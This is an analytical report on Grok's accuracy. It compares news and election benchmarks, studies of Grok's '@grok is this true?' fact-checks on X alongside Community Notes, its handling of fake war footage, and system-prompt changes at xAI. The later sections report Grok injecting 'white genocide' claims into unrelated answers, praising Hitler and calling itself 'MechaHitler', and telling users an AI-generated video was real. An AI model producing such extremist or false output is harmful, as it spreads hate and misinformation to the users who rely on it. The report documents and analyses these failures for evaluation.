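Access to the BBC probably doesn't explain Grok's ten-point lead over GPT-5, though, because Grok answered most questions correctly without citing the BBC. If every answer that cited the BBC was right, then 66.5 of the other 71.5 answers in every 100 were also right, or 93%. If some of the answers citing the BBC were wrong, Grok's accuracy on the rest was even higher. Access to the BBC could explain more of the lead if Grok also read BBC pages without citing them, and about 12% of its answers cited nothing at all.

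An older test looked only at citations. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a comparison of eight AI search tools, including Grok 2 and Grok 3. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the testers took 200 articles from 20 publishers and asked each tool to identify every article and credit its source. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, who ran the test, reported that Grok 3 got 94% wrong and that 154 of its 200 links led to error pages.

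The Tow Center's result doesn't contradict Grok 4's 95% a year later. Grok 3 was only weeks old when it was tested, and a tool can answer questions about the news correctly even if it fails to find where a passage comes from. Bad citations do seem to have continued after Grok 3, since only 32% of the sources Grok 4.3 listed in the Just Facts test existed and supported its answer.

### Forum AI's whole answers

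Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published a much less favorable result in May 2026. Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded the company in 2025. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes a test of four chatbots on 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer questions. Forum AI counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained any verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution.

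| | Grok | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one error, all topics | 43% | 41% | 25% | 9% |

Grok did even worse on election questions. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, reported an error in nearly 52% of Grok's answers, the highest rate of the four chatbots. The rate for all four together was nearly 36%. Forum AI didn't name the version of Grok in its announcement. Grok 4.3 was the newest at the time, but the company collected answers over several months, so some may have come from an earlier version.

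Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges. The company had former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both parties define a good answer, then adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains that the judges received the experts' reasoning as well as their verdicts.

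The judges agreed with the experts on 86% of answers, so some of the errors they found in Grok's answers may not be real. But the same judges found errors in only 9% of ChatGPT's answers, so they can hardly be wrongly flagging much more than 9% of error-free answers. If they did so at that rate for Grok too, at least 37% of its answers would still contain a real error. The main weakness in this argument is that Grok's answers may be longer or harder to check, which would give the judges more chances to make mistakes.

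The count also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Grok gave a wrong detail in 37% of its answers about finance and markets, where typical mistakes across the four chatbots included a share price that was off by a few dollars. In an answer about Iran, Grok said US assessments had found that no effective Iranian navy or air force remained operational, while public reports described Iran's forces as degraded. The error about Iran could change someone's view of a war, but it counts the same as a wrong share price.

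Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, citing Forum AI's white paper, reports that the four chatbots made errors on 44% of prompts about breaking news, compared with 26% of "evergreen" prompts, whose answers don't change from week to week. When Statement asked Grok about its score, the reply mentioned aggressive sourcing from X as a possible cause. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can't inspect how its maker built it. Forum AI's figures suggest that Grok's use of commercial sources is another possible cause. Grok cited at least one such source, such as a retailer or consulting firm, in 74% of its answers. For a question about liberals' views on guns, it cited the blog of an online ammunition shop.

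Forum AI also announced that a chatbot's answer about the midterms had a 90% chance of being flawed. Flawed answers included those that had a partisan lean or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, even if every fact in them was right, so the 90% figure is not a factual error rate.

Grok's failures leaned right four times as often as left, and 76% of its failures on election prompts leaned right. The other three chatbots' failures leaned mostly left. One prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy, and another stated that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while ChatGPT agreed with both statements. This pattern is closer to Convovo's result for Grok 4.7 than to the Washington Post's near-tie for Grok 4.3, although the share of failures that leaned right doesn't measure the lean of the many answers that passed.

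### Voting rules in ten states

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), they wrote 15 ordinary election questions for each of ten states, such as whether someone else can return a voter's ballot, and asked them in English and Spanish. They used Grok 4.3 through OpenRouter with web search on. A language model flagged possible problems in the answers, and seven analysts then coded the answers against information from official sources.

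The coding separates flawed answers into several types. An incomplete answer gets the main point right but omits a detail, such as a deadline, whose absence could mislead a voter. An outdated answer gives the rules of an earlier election. An inaccurate answer contradicts the official information in some other way.

In English, 66% of Grok's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5 and 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 64%. With 150 answers per model, Grok's 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 73%, so its score was clearly below the top two but not distinguishable from the other three. In Spanish, Grok's score fell by about 10 points, compared with an average fall of 16.

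Grok's score of 66% counts incomplete answers as failures, along with outdated and inaccurate ones. Across all six models, 16% of the English answers were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The report's text doesn't break these figures down by model. If Grok's failures split the same way, about 19% of its answers were incomplete and 15% were outdated or inaccurate. The 15% is probably too high, because DeepSeek alone produced more than half of the outdated answers.

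Some of the mistakes were clearly Grok's. Grok and every other model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to resolve a mismatch between the signature on their mail ballot and the one on file. They said five business days after the election, but in 2026 it was five calendar days. All six models also said, in at least one of the two languages, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, though a court had ended that practice in 2025. When every model makes the same mistake, the likely cause is that old pages are easier to find than new ones.

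Grok did best on a different part of the test, in which De la Fuente and colleagues asked five leading questions per state, such as how many elections illegal "ballot harvesters" (people who collect other voters' ballots) had influenced without anyone finding out. Grok refuted the misleading claim every time, in both languages, and was the only model to do so for a question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. An LLM graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them.

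That perfect score seems at odds with Grok's 33% false-claim rate in NewsGuard's audit and its many entries on Full Fact's list. Much of the difference comes from which claims were tested. Journalists and officials have been rebutting stories about hacked voting machines since 2020, so a search finds plenty of reliable pages. Full Fact asked about claims that nobody had checked yet. The models may also have changed between tests, and ISD didn't include requests from someone posing as a propagandist.

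In ISD's test, no model's answers linked to X. Grok 4.7 cited X in 41% of its answers when Convovo asked it to choose candidates. The different Grok version may explain this, but so may the task, since state election offices publish registration deadlines but not advice on whom to vote for.

### Why Grok's rank changes

The three tests put Grok and OpenAI's models in opposite orders.

| Test | What counts as a good answer | Grok | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
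|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC questions, February | The right option out of five | 95.0% (Grok 4) | 85.0% (GPT-5) | 93.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 90.4% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Forum AI, published in May | No factual error anywhere | 57.1% | 91.1% | 75.4% | 58.9% |
| ISD in English, June | Accurate and complete | 66% (Grok 4.3) | 89% (GPT-5.5) | 84% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 64% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

Part of Grok's fall arises because a written answer may contain a dozen facts, while a multiple-choice question tests only one. If each statement has a 95% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, the chance that an answer with *n* statements has no errors is 0.95 to the power *n*, or 77% for five statements and 57% for eleven. Grok could therefore score 95% in the BBC test and 57% in Forum AI's without becoming less reliable. At the 82% accuracy estimated for free answers, three statements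 would be enough to lower the score to about 55%.

The same arithmetic can't explain why ChatGPT's score rose. If 85% of its statements were right, even one-statement answers would be free of errors only 85% of the time, not 91%. So either OpenAI's models improved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is plausible, or the BBC questions were unusually hard for a model that doesn't use the BBC.

Switching to free text doesn't by itself reverse the order either, since the models kept their ranks when Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options. But those answers still had to supply only one fact. The Just Facts test used Grok 4.3 and ChatGPT 5.5, the same generation of models that ISD tested. The two models finished one question apart on its 100 multiple-choice questions, but 23 points apart on ISD's written answers. The questions also differed, but the results suggest that Grok 4.3 has less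 trouble picking out a fact than writing a full answer that is entirely accurate and leaves out nothing important.

ChatGPT beat Grok by a wide margin under both Forum AI's and ISD's scoring rules, so its lead is hard to attribute to shorter answers. Forum AI penalises any false statement, which favours a chatbot that makes fewer statements, but ISD penalises omissions, which can count against short answers. ChatGPT was probably the more reliable of the two for questions about news or voting in the spring of 2026.

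Results for other chatbots also show how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. NPR reported on an October 2026 test by Innovating for the Public Good, which covered seven AI products but not Grok. Across all its election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, close to ISD's 12% for the same two categories. Forum AI's 36% for election answers is much higher, but Forum AI asked different questions and failed any answer with even one wrong detail.

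None of these figures is for Grok 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7. Forum AI has since tested eight models on election questions, and almost 40% of the answers had at least one error, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. The story gives no separate rate for Grok, but it reports that the models did worse on questions about how to vote than on questions about the candidates.

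### Answers without search, and declining to answer

Grok's good result on the BBC questions depended almost entirely on search. On the 25 English-language questions asked each day, Grok 4 averaged 0.8 errors with search on and 12.2 with it off. Its accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, the largest drop of any model tested, while GPT-5's fell by 31.

This isn't a fault in itself, since no model can know this morning's news from its training. Even the 51% that Grok got right without search overstates what it knew, because guessing among five options is right a fifth of the time. We would expect about the same score from a model that knew 39% of the answers and guessed the rest. Some of that 39% would be reasonable inferences about stories that had been running for months.

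The no-search questions had no "I don't know" option, so they can't show whether Grok would have said it didn't know. Measuring that requires counting non-answers separately from wrong answers, and reports of chatbot tests often confuse the two. In October 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described a Washington Post test in which six popular chatbots were asked to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in 48% of the time. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) called this "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but also reported that the chatbots were wrong in 22% of the cases where they did name a district. Out of 100 addresses, that makes 48 without a district, about 11 with the wrong one and 41 with the right one.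 Voters given no district have to look it up, while those given the wrong one may read about candidates who aren't on their ballot.

Closed-book tests, in which models answer factual questions without web search, can measure this directly if models are allowed to decline to answer. Google's FACTS Leaderboard, from December 2025, scores models on four kinds of factual task. Even the best models were wrong about one time in three, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025).

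Artificial Analysis's Omniscience test subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for declining to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. Grok 4.7 would score about 32, based on its accuracy and hallucination rate. It declined to answer most of the questions it did not get right.

That is much more cautious than xAI's advertising of a chatbot that never equivocates would suggest. It also resembles Grok 4.7's behaviour in Convovo's small test without search, where it declined to name a candidate in 27 of 30 races. With search on, a model nearly always finds something to base an answer on, and must then judge whether the page is current and covers the right place. The Arizona deadline error was a mistake of that kind, and a closed-book score can't show whether Grok 4.7 would still make it.

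## Grok as a fact-checker on X

X users often ask Grok whether somebody else's post is true. These exchanges are public, so researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of them to see what people ask and how well Grok answers. Unlike in most of the tests so far, the questions come from ordinary users rather than researchers.

### Two ways to check a post

Since March 2025, X users have been able to question a post by replying to it with something like "@grok is this true?" The answers are often under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median wait of 59 seconds for requests made in January and February 2026. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it between August and November 2025. X now limits replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

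Community Notes, X's older fact-checking method, depends on volunteers. A contributor writes a note about a post and labels the post "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Roughly 90% of notes never appear, according to Indicator.

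X doesn't simply count votes. In simplified form, its algorithm models each rating as

rating = μ + *g* + *q* + *v* × *w*,

where μ is the average rating, *g* is how generous the rater is, *q* is how helpful the note is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *w* is the viewpoint that the note appeals to. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings themselves.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and all raters are equally generous (*g* = 0). Nine raters come from one side (*v* = 1) and one comes from the other (*v* = −1). If only the nine like a note, 90% of raters find it helpful, but the model fits their ratings with *w* = 0.5 and μ + *q* = 0.5, which gives 1 for the nine and 0 for the tenth. If all ten like a note, *w* is 0 and μ + *q* is 1. X displays notes with a high enough *q*, so popularity with one side isn't enough.

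X displays only Community Notes that call a post misleading. Contributors can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but only other raters see them. Grok can tell readers either that a post is wrong or that it is accurate.

### What people ask, and who sees the answer

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last week of August 2025. They used a language model to classify 41,735 English conversations collected between mid-August and mid-November 2025. About 51% involved a search for information, 21.7% involved fact-checking, and in 18.9% users wanted support for their own argument. A conversation could belong to several categories. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 requests in many languages from March to May 2025 and labelled 17.8% as verification. Nearly 80% of the requests were replies in an existing thread.

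Many of these requests are part of an argument. Mei and colleagues assigned Grok one role in each conversation. The most common was "oracle", a source of information (34.6%), followed by "advocate", where the user wanted support for a position (19.4%), and "adversary", where Grok opposed the user (12.2%). In 11.2% of conversations, Grok was a "truth arbiter", settling a disputed fact. Tagging Grok can also be safer than confronting someone directly. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, studied people who tag Grok instead.

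Grok often didn't give users the support they wanted. Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in Grok, which frequently defended its answers but apologised and changed its position when it recognised a mistake. The later Grok 4.3 similarly resisted pressure in Vetto's test. Grok acted as an adversary in 16.9% of conversations with users whose profiles suggested patriotism or conservatism, a higher share than average, and some users accused it of serving left-wing ideology.

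Few people see the replies. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the post that started the conversation had a median of 39,304. A wrong answer therefore misleads few people besides the one who asked, but correct answers also do little to stop a viral falsehood. Users typically ask late as well, with Bobek and colleagues finding that requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post.

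### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

The largest study of whether these replies are right is *Fact-checking using AI*, which Renault, Mosleh, Lin, Pennycook and Rand last revised in September 2026. According to Wack and Warren, it covers X users' 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or a rival bot on X from the AI search company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Three professional fact-checkers rated 188 of the posts that both bots had answered, calling each one true, false or uncertain. Grok 3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

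Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 58% of the time. If all three fact-checkers rated every post, the highest possible rate was between 73% and 80%, because they often disagreed with each other. The maximum was 80% if at least two of them agreed on every post, since a rater could then always side with the majority. It was 73% if they always either all agreed or gave three different ratings. Grok was well below this maximum, but it agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. The rate doesn't measure how serious the disagreements were, because calling a false post "uncertain" counts the same as calling it true.

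An earlier draft of *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), from February, was less favourable to Grok. It reported that Grok agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

| | February 2026 draft | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking requests to both bots | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
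| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

The larger sample probably explains much of the change. If the 188 posts include the original 100 with the same ratings, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers about 62% of the time on the 88 new posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 54% of the time. Differences of this size can easily arise by chance, since the margin of error on Grok's rate is up to 10 points with 100 posts and up to 7 with 188. The researchers may also have counted different replies, since the newer figure is for Grok 3 and the older one is for "the Grok bot", which had probably moved to Grok 4 before the study period ended. Other researchers, including Bobek and colleagues, have quoted the 54.5%, but the September figure is the better estimate.

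In the February draft, versions of Grok that the researchers used through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Their rate of agreement wasn't significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other. These versions may have had better instructions or more room to reason. They also answered later, because the researchers chose posts that the bots had already answered, and by then journalists may have published reports that the bot couldn't have found. The bot's result is closer to what people on X received than the API result, which shows what Grok could do under better conditions.

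Renault and colleagues also compared Grok and Perplexity in February. The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong. This means that at least 6.8% of the two bots' combined verdicts on the posts they both rated were wrong. The true share is probably higher, since both bots can make the same mistake.

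A survey experiment in the draft tested whether such fact-checks influence people, using 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check affected the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen when the bot was identified as Perplexity. Grok's reputation can therefore affect how people respond to a fact-check, regardless of the fact-check's quality.

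### Whose posts Grok rated inaccurate

Users who asked Grok for fact-checks in 2025 were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users were more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

This is evidence against the idea that Grok protected Republicans on X or told its mostly Republican questioners what they wanted to hear. It isn't evidence of bias against Republicans either, because an accurate checker flags one party more often if more of its posts are false. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research with professional fact-checkers and with crowds of ordinary people found the same pattern.

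The pattern doesn't rule out bias, though. Users chose which posts to ask about, and they may have picked especially doubtful posts by Republicans. Grok and Perplexity may also share a political lean if they were trained on similar text and search similar news sites, so their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. And Grok could have been too lenient with Republicans while still flagging their posts more often. If 30% of the Republican posts and 15% of the Democratic posts were false, a bot that missed a quarter of the false Republican posts and made no other errors would flag 22.5% of Republican posts and 15% of Democratic ones.

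A better test would use fact-checkers' ratings to compare Grok's errors on each party's posts. The 188 posts are too few for this, because even if half came from each party, the margin of error on each party's agreement rate would be up to 10 percentage points either way.

### Half of the doubted posts judged true

Wack and Warren studied how often people doubt accurate posts. They took a random tenth of the replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained phrases such as "is this true". After removing deleted posts and posts that were replies, they had requests about 29,294 posts. They used a small version of Claude to sort Grok's answers by verdict. When Claude and a human coder both found a clear true or false verdict in an answer, their labels matched at least 95% of the time.

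Of the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Of the posts it rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true.

Grok's verdicts can be wrong, so this doesn't establish that half of the posts were accurate. To check the verdicts, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the cases to Perplexity's search model without showing it Grok's answers. When Perplexity reached a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was always right, Grok was wrong in about one in six of its "true" verdicts and one in five of its "false" ones. But Perplexity also makes mistakes, and the two models can agree on an error if they find the same bad source.

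The overall share of true posts could be about right even if many verdicts are wrong, because the errors in each direction nearly cancel. Treating Perplexity's judgments as correct changes the share only slightly, to 50.2% when each request counts separately.

Much of the apparent gap between the 80% to 84% agreement here and the 57.9% in the study with professional fact-checkers comes from how the researchers treated uncertainty. The higher figures leave out mixed verdicts and cases that Perplexity couldn't settle. If those cases count, Perplexity agreed with 74.5% of Grok's true verdicts and 71% of its false ones. Where Grok's verdict was mixed, Perplexity was also undecided or gave a mixed judgment on 16.5% of posts. Weighting these rates by how often Grok gave each verdict brings overall agreement down to about 61%.

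Users often couldn't easily check Grok's reasoning, because only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8% gave no evidence. Grok also contradicted itself on 233 posts in the sample, telling one user that the post was true and another that it was false. At most 4,530 posts had more than one clear verdict, so this happened on at least 5% of the posts where it could have.

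### Grok compared with Community Notes

Grok covers far more posts than Community Notes. Contributors had written no note on 84.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed a note on only 3.3%. The typical displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first sampled request to Grok. The real delay was probably longer, because the sample contains only a tenth of the requests and may have missed earlier ones.

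About 800 posts had both a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok. Grok judged 152 of them, or 19%, to be true. These are not all direct conflicts, because some notes accept a post's main claim but object to its framing or add context. Claude found 98 notes on the 152 posts that called the main claim false, so Grok and a note directly contradicted each other on at most 12% of the 800 posts. An earlier draft of the study by Renault and colleagues found somewhat more disagreement. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had called misleading.

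Copying doesn't explain most of Grok's agreement with the notes, since only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had one before the first request in the sample. But notes can also be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review described a note that wrongly disputed when a video of the "No Kings" protests was filmed. A screenshot of the note spread before contributors had finished rating it.

Grok is probably most useful for confirming posts that people wrongly doubt. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, and raters called these notes helpful more often than notes that disputed a post. X's rules kept all the confirming notes hidden. Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations, because they mostly choose claims that look false. Only 8% of the verdicts in a collection from 39 organisations were "true".

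### Fresh footage in two wars

Grok has done much worse at checking new pictures and videos from wars. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by the disinformation research group DFRLab, analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025 about the conflict, when Grok 3 was the newest version. Nearly half of the posts concerned misinformation or verification.

A post with an AI-generated video, supposedly of the ruins of Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok said in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at the airport. In others it correctly rejected the claim, and it sometimes gave both answers within the same minute.

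Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and cited "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" as text in the video, although the only text in it was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic. Others linked the damage to a real missile attack on Ben Gurion by Yemen's Houthi movement the month before.

Grok's answers improved after a Community Note appeared. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to reject the video, although some later replies still called the footage real. The correct replies probably reached few of the people who had seen the video. Mei and colleagues found that Grok's replies averaged 147 views later that year. At that rate, all 312 replies together would have had about 46,000 views, less than 1% of the video's total.

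Grok also told users that another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, appeared to be real, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. These reports were poor evidence that the video was real, because a real attack leads people to post fake videos as well as real footage.

Grok was more careful with a wartime claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of its answers and found that it consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

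The next war brought similar problems, but also evidence that Grok can use good fact-checks quickly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviewed replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. Mentions rose from 3 on 27 February 2026 to 147 the next day, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and to 214 on 1 March. They reached 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April.

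Many of these replies concerned the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some users falsely claimed that footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok helped counter the false claims by repeatedly citing its findings.

The review can't show how accurate Grok was during the war, because it includes only replies that mentioned Factnameh. Grok probably did worse where it had no fact-check to cite, and ASL19 acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated images. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that Grok had confidently spread false information about US strikes on Iran and about the Bondi Beach attack in Australia.

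### Why a decent average can hide these failures

Wack and Warren classified only 5% of the answered requests as questions about whether a picture, video or recording was authentic. If Grok got 30% of those right and 85% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 82%. If it got every one of them wrong, the figure would fall only to 81%. In the first days of a war, when perhaps half of the requests concern footage, the same Grok would be right 58% of the time. (Claude saw only the text of the posts, so it may have classed some questions about videos as questions about claims.)

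The comparison with Perplexity would also miss many of these errors. Perplexity received the text of each post and a notice that an image or video was attached, but not the image or video itself. It could support a claim that an airport had been bombed but could not detect that the footage was artificial.

Averages over posts can also hide inconsistent answers. Nearly a third of the people who asked about the airport video before the note appeared were falsely told that it showed damage in Tel Aviv. Most of Grok's replies about the video didn't confirm this, so a study that took the most common verdict on each post would count this one as a success. Mantzarlis therefore advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news, while accepting research suggesting that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

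Cameron Martel, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with familiar myths, but that language models have no existing body of information about current events. Full Fact's test of fake images and other new claims showed that search often helps only after somebody has published a fact-check.

### Whether Grok weakens Community Notes

Volunteers may have less reason to write Community Notes if users can get an answer from Grok in a minute. To test this, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's arrival to predict activity on Community Notes without it. Indicator reported that contributors, requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below the prediction in the following three months. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes, but said their data couldn't show that Grok had caused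 it.

Three months is a short time for predicting a trend, and other changes on X that spring could explain the decline. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that requests to Grok affected whether a note appeared on an individual post. That doesn't contradict Zhou and Hou, since Grok could reduce interest in Community Notes overall without affecting one post more than another.

In Wack and Warren's data, the number of notes written per month fell from about 87,000 in 2024 to 67,000 in 2025, then rose to 97,000 in the first nine months of 2026. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that human volunteers came back, because X began allowing AI programs to write notes in September 2025. By early January 2026, those programs produced about 18% of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator.

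*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) found that most of the AI-written notes that raters approved were on posts where no human had proposed one. AI writers seem to extend coverage, but people still have to rate their notes. Community Notes also relies heavily on the most active 1% of authors, who have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Losing even a few hundred of these authors could considerably reduce the number of helpful notes.

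Such losses would probably hurt Grok too. It rejected the airport video more reliably after contributors had written a note, and it used Factnameh's investigation to answer questions about Minab. Some fact-checkers already block AI companies' web crawlers, which makes their work harder for AI systems to find. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked these crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

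## Whether Grok's answers follow its owner's views

In several known cases, somebody at xAI changed Grok's political answers, and the changes came to light on @grok, the account people use for fact-checking. Some of the changed answers were close to things Elon Musk had said.

Testers can look for Musk's influence on Grok in three ways, although they can't run it under another owner. They can ask Grok the same questions before and after xAI changes its instructions. They can compare its answers on topics where Musk has a well-known opinion with its answers on topics where he doesn't. They can also ask the same questions about Musk and his companies as about other people and companies.

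### South Africa and "MechaHitler"

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects with comments on "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans are victims of a genocide. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* gives one example, a question about why business software is hard to replace. Journalists, courts and human rights groups have disputed the claim. Musk had accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide" of white people, as Arab News noted.

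xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, ordering a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. The order reportedly applied "even if the query is unrelated", according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, which would explain the odd replies. Grok later also expressed doubt that the Nazis killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed this to the same change. An instruction about South Africa wouldn't obviously have that effect, so either the change was broader than xAI's statement suggested or the explanation was incomplete.

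Musk was openly involved in the changes of July 2025. In June he had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". That weekend xAI added an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. Another new instruction encouraged "politically incorrect" answers. Soon afterwards, Grok's answer to a user described electing more Democrats as "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, Fortune (2025) reported.

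On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But in its apology the company blamed "deprecated code" for making Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

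These replies are evidence that xAI's efforts to make Grok less "woke" had effects the company didn't want. They don't show Grok copying Musk's opinions, because he doesn't publicly admire Hitler. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk called it "surprisingly hard" to avoid both extremes. He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that the underlying model contained "too much garbage". Musk was therefore working on Grok's instructions himself, without much control over the results.

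### The New York Times' before-and-after test

In an analysis published in September 2025, the New York Times measured how such changes affected Grok's political lean, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok the questions through the API and added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. If the underlying model stays the same, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the prompt.

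The Decoder and WBUR (2025) describe three answers that changed:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Grok couldn't say without "neutral statistics" (16 May prompt) | The left, by number of incidents (6 July prompt) |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "Low fertility rates" |

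Musk had complained about Grok's answers on the first and third subjects and promised to fix them. In June, Grok had told an X user that right-wing attacks tend to be deadlier, which several studies support. Its July answer on violence counted incidents instead of deaths. Its new answer on the greatest threat is one of Musk's best-known opinions.

The overall result was less one-sided than these examples. By 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers (at least 21) had moved to the right and about a third (about 14) had moved to the left. If the split was 21 to 14, one at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten if each answer was equally likely to move either way. The pattern by subject is more informative. Most of the answers that moved left were on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).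 Musk is conservative on many of these issues, so the new prompts didn't simply make Grok agree with him.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that lacks these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison suggests that the instructions caused the slant, but it can't show that xAI intended every change, and the shifts to the left look like accidents.

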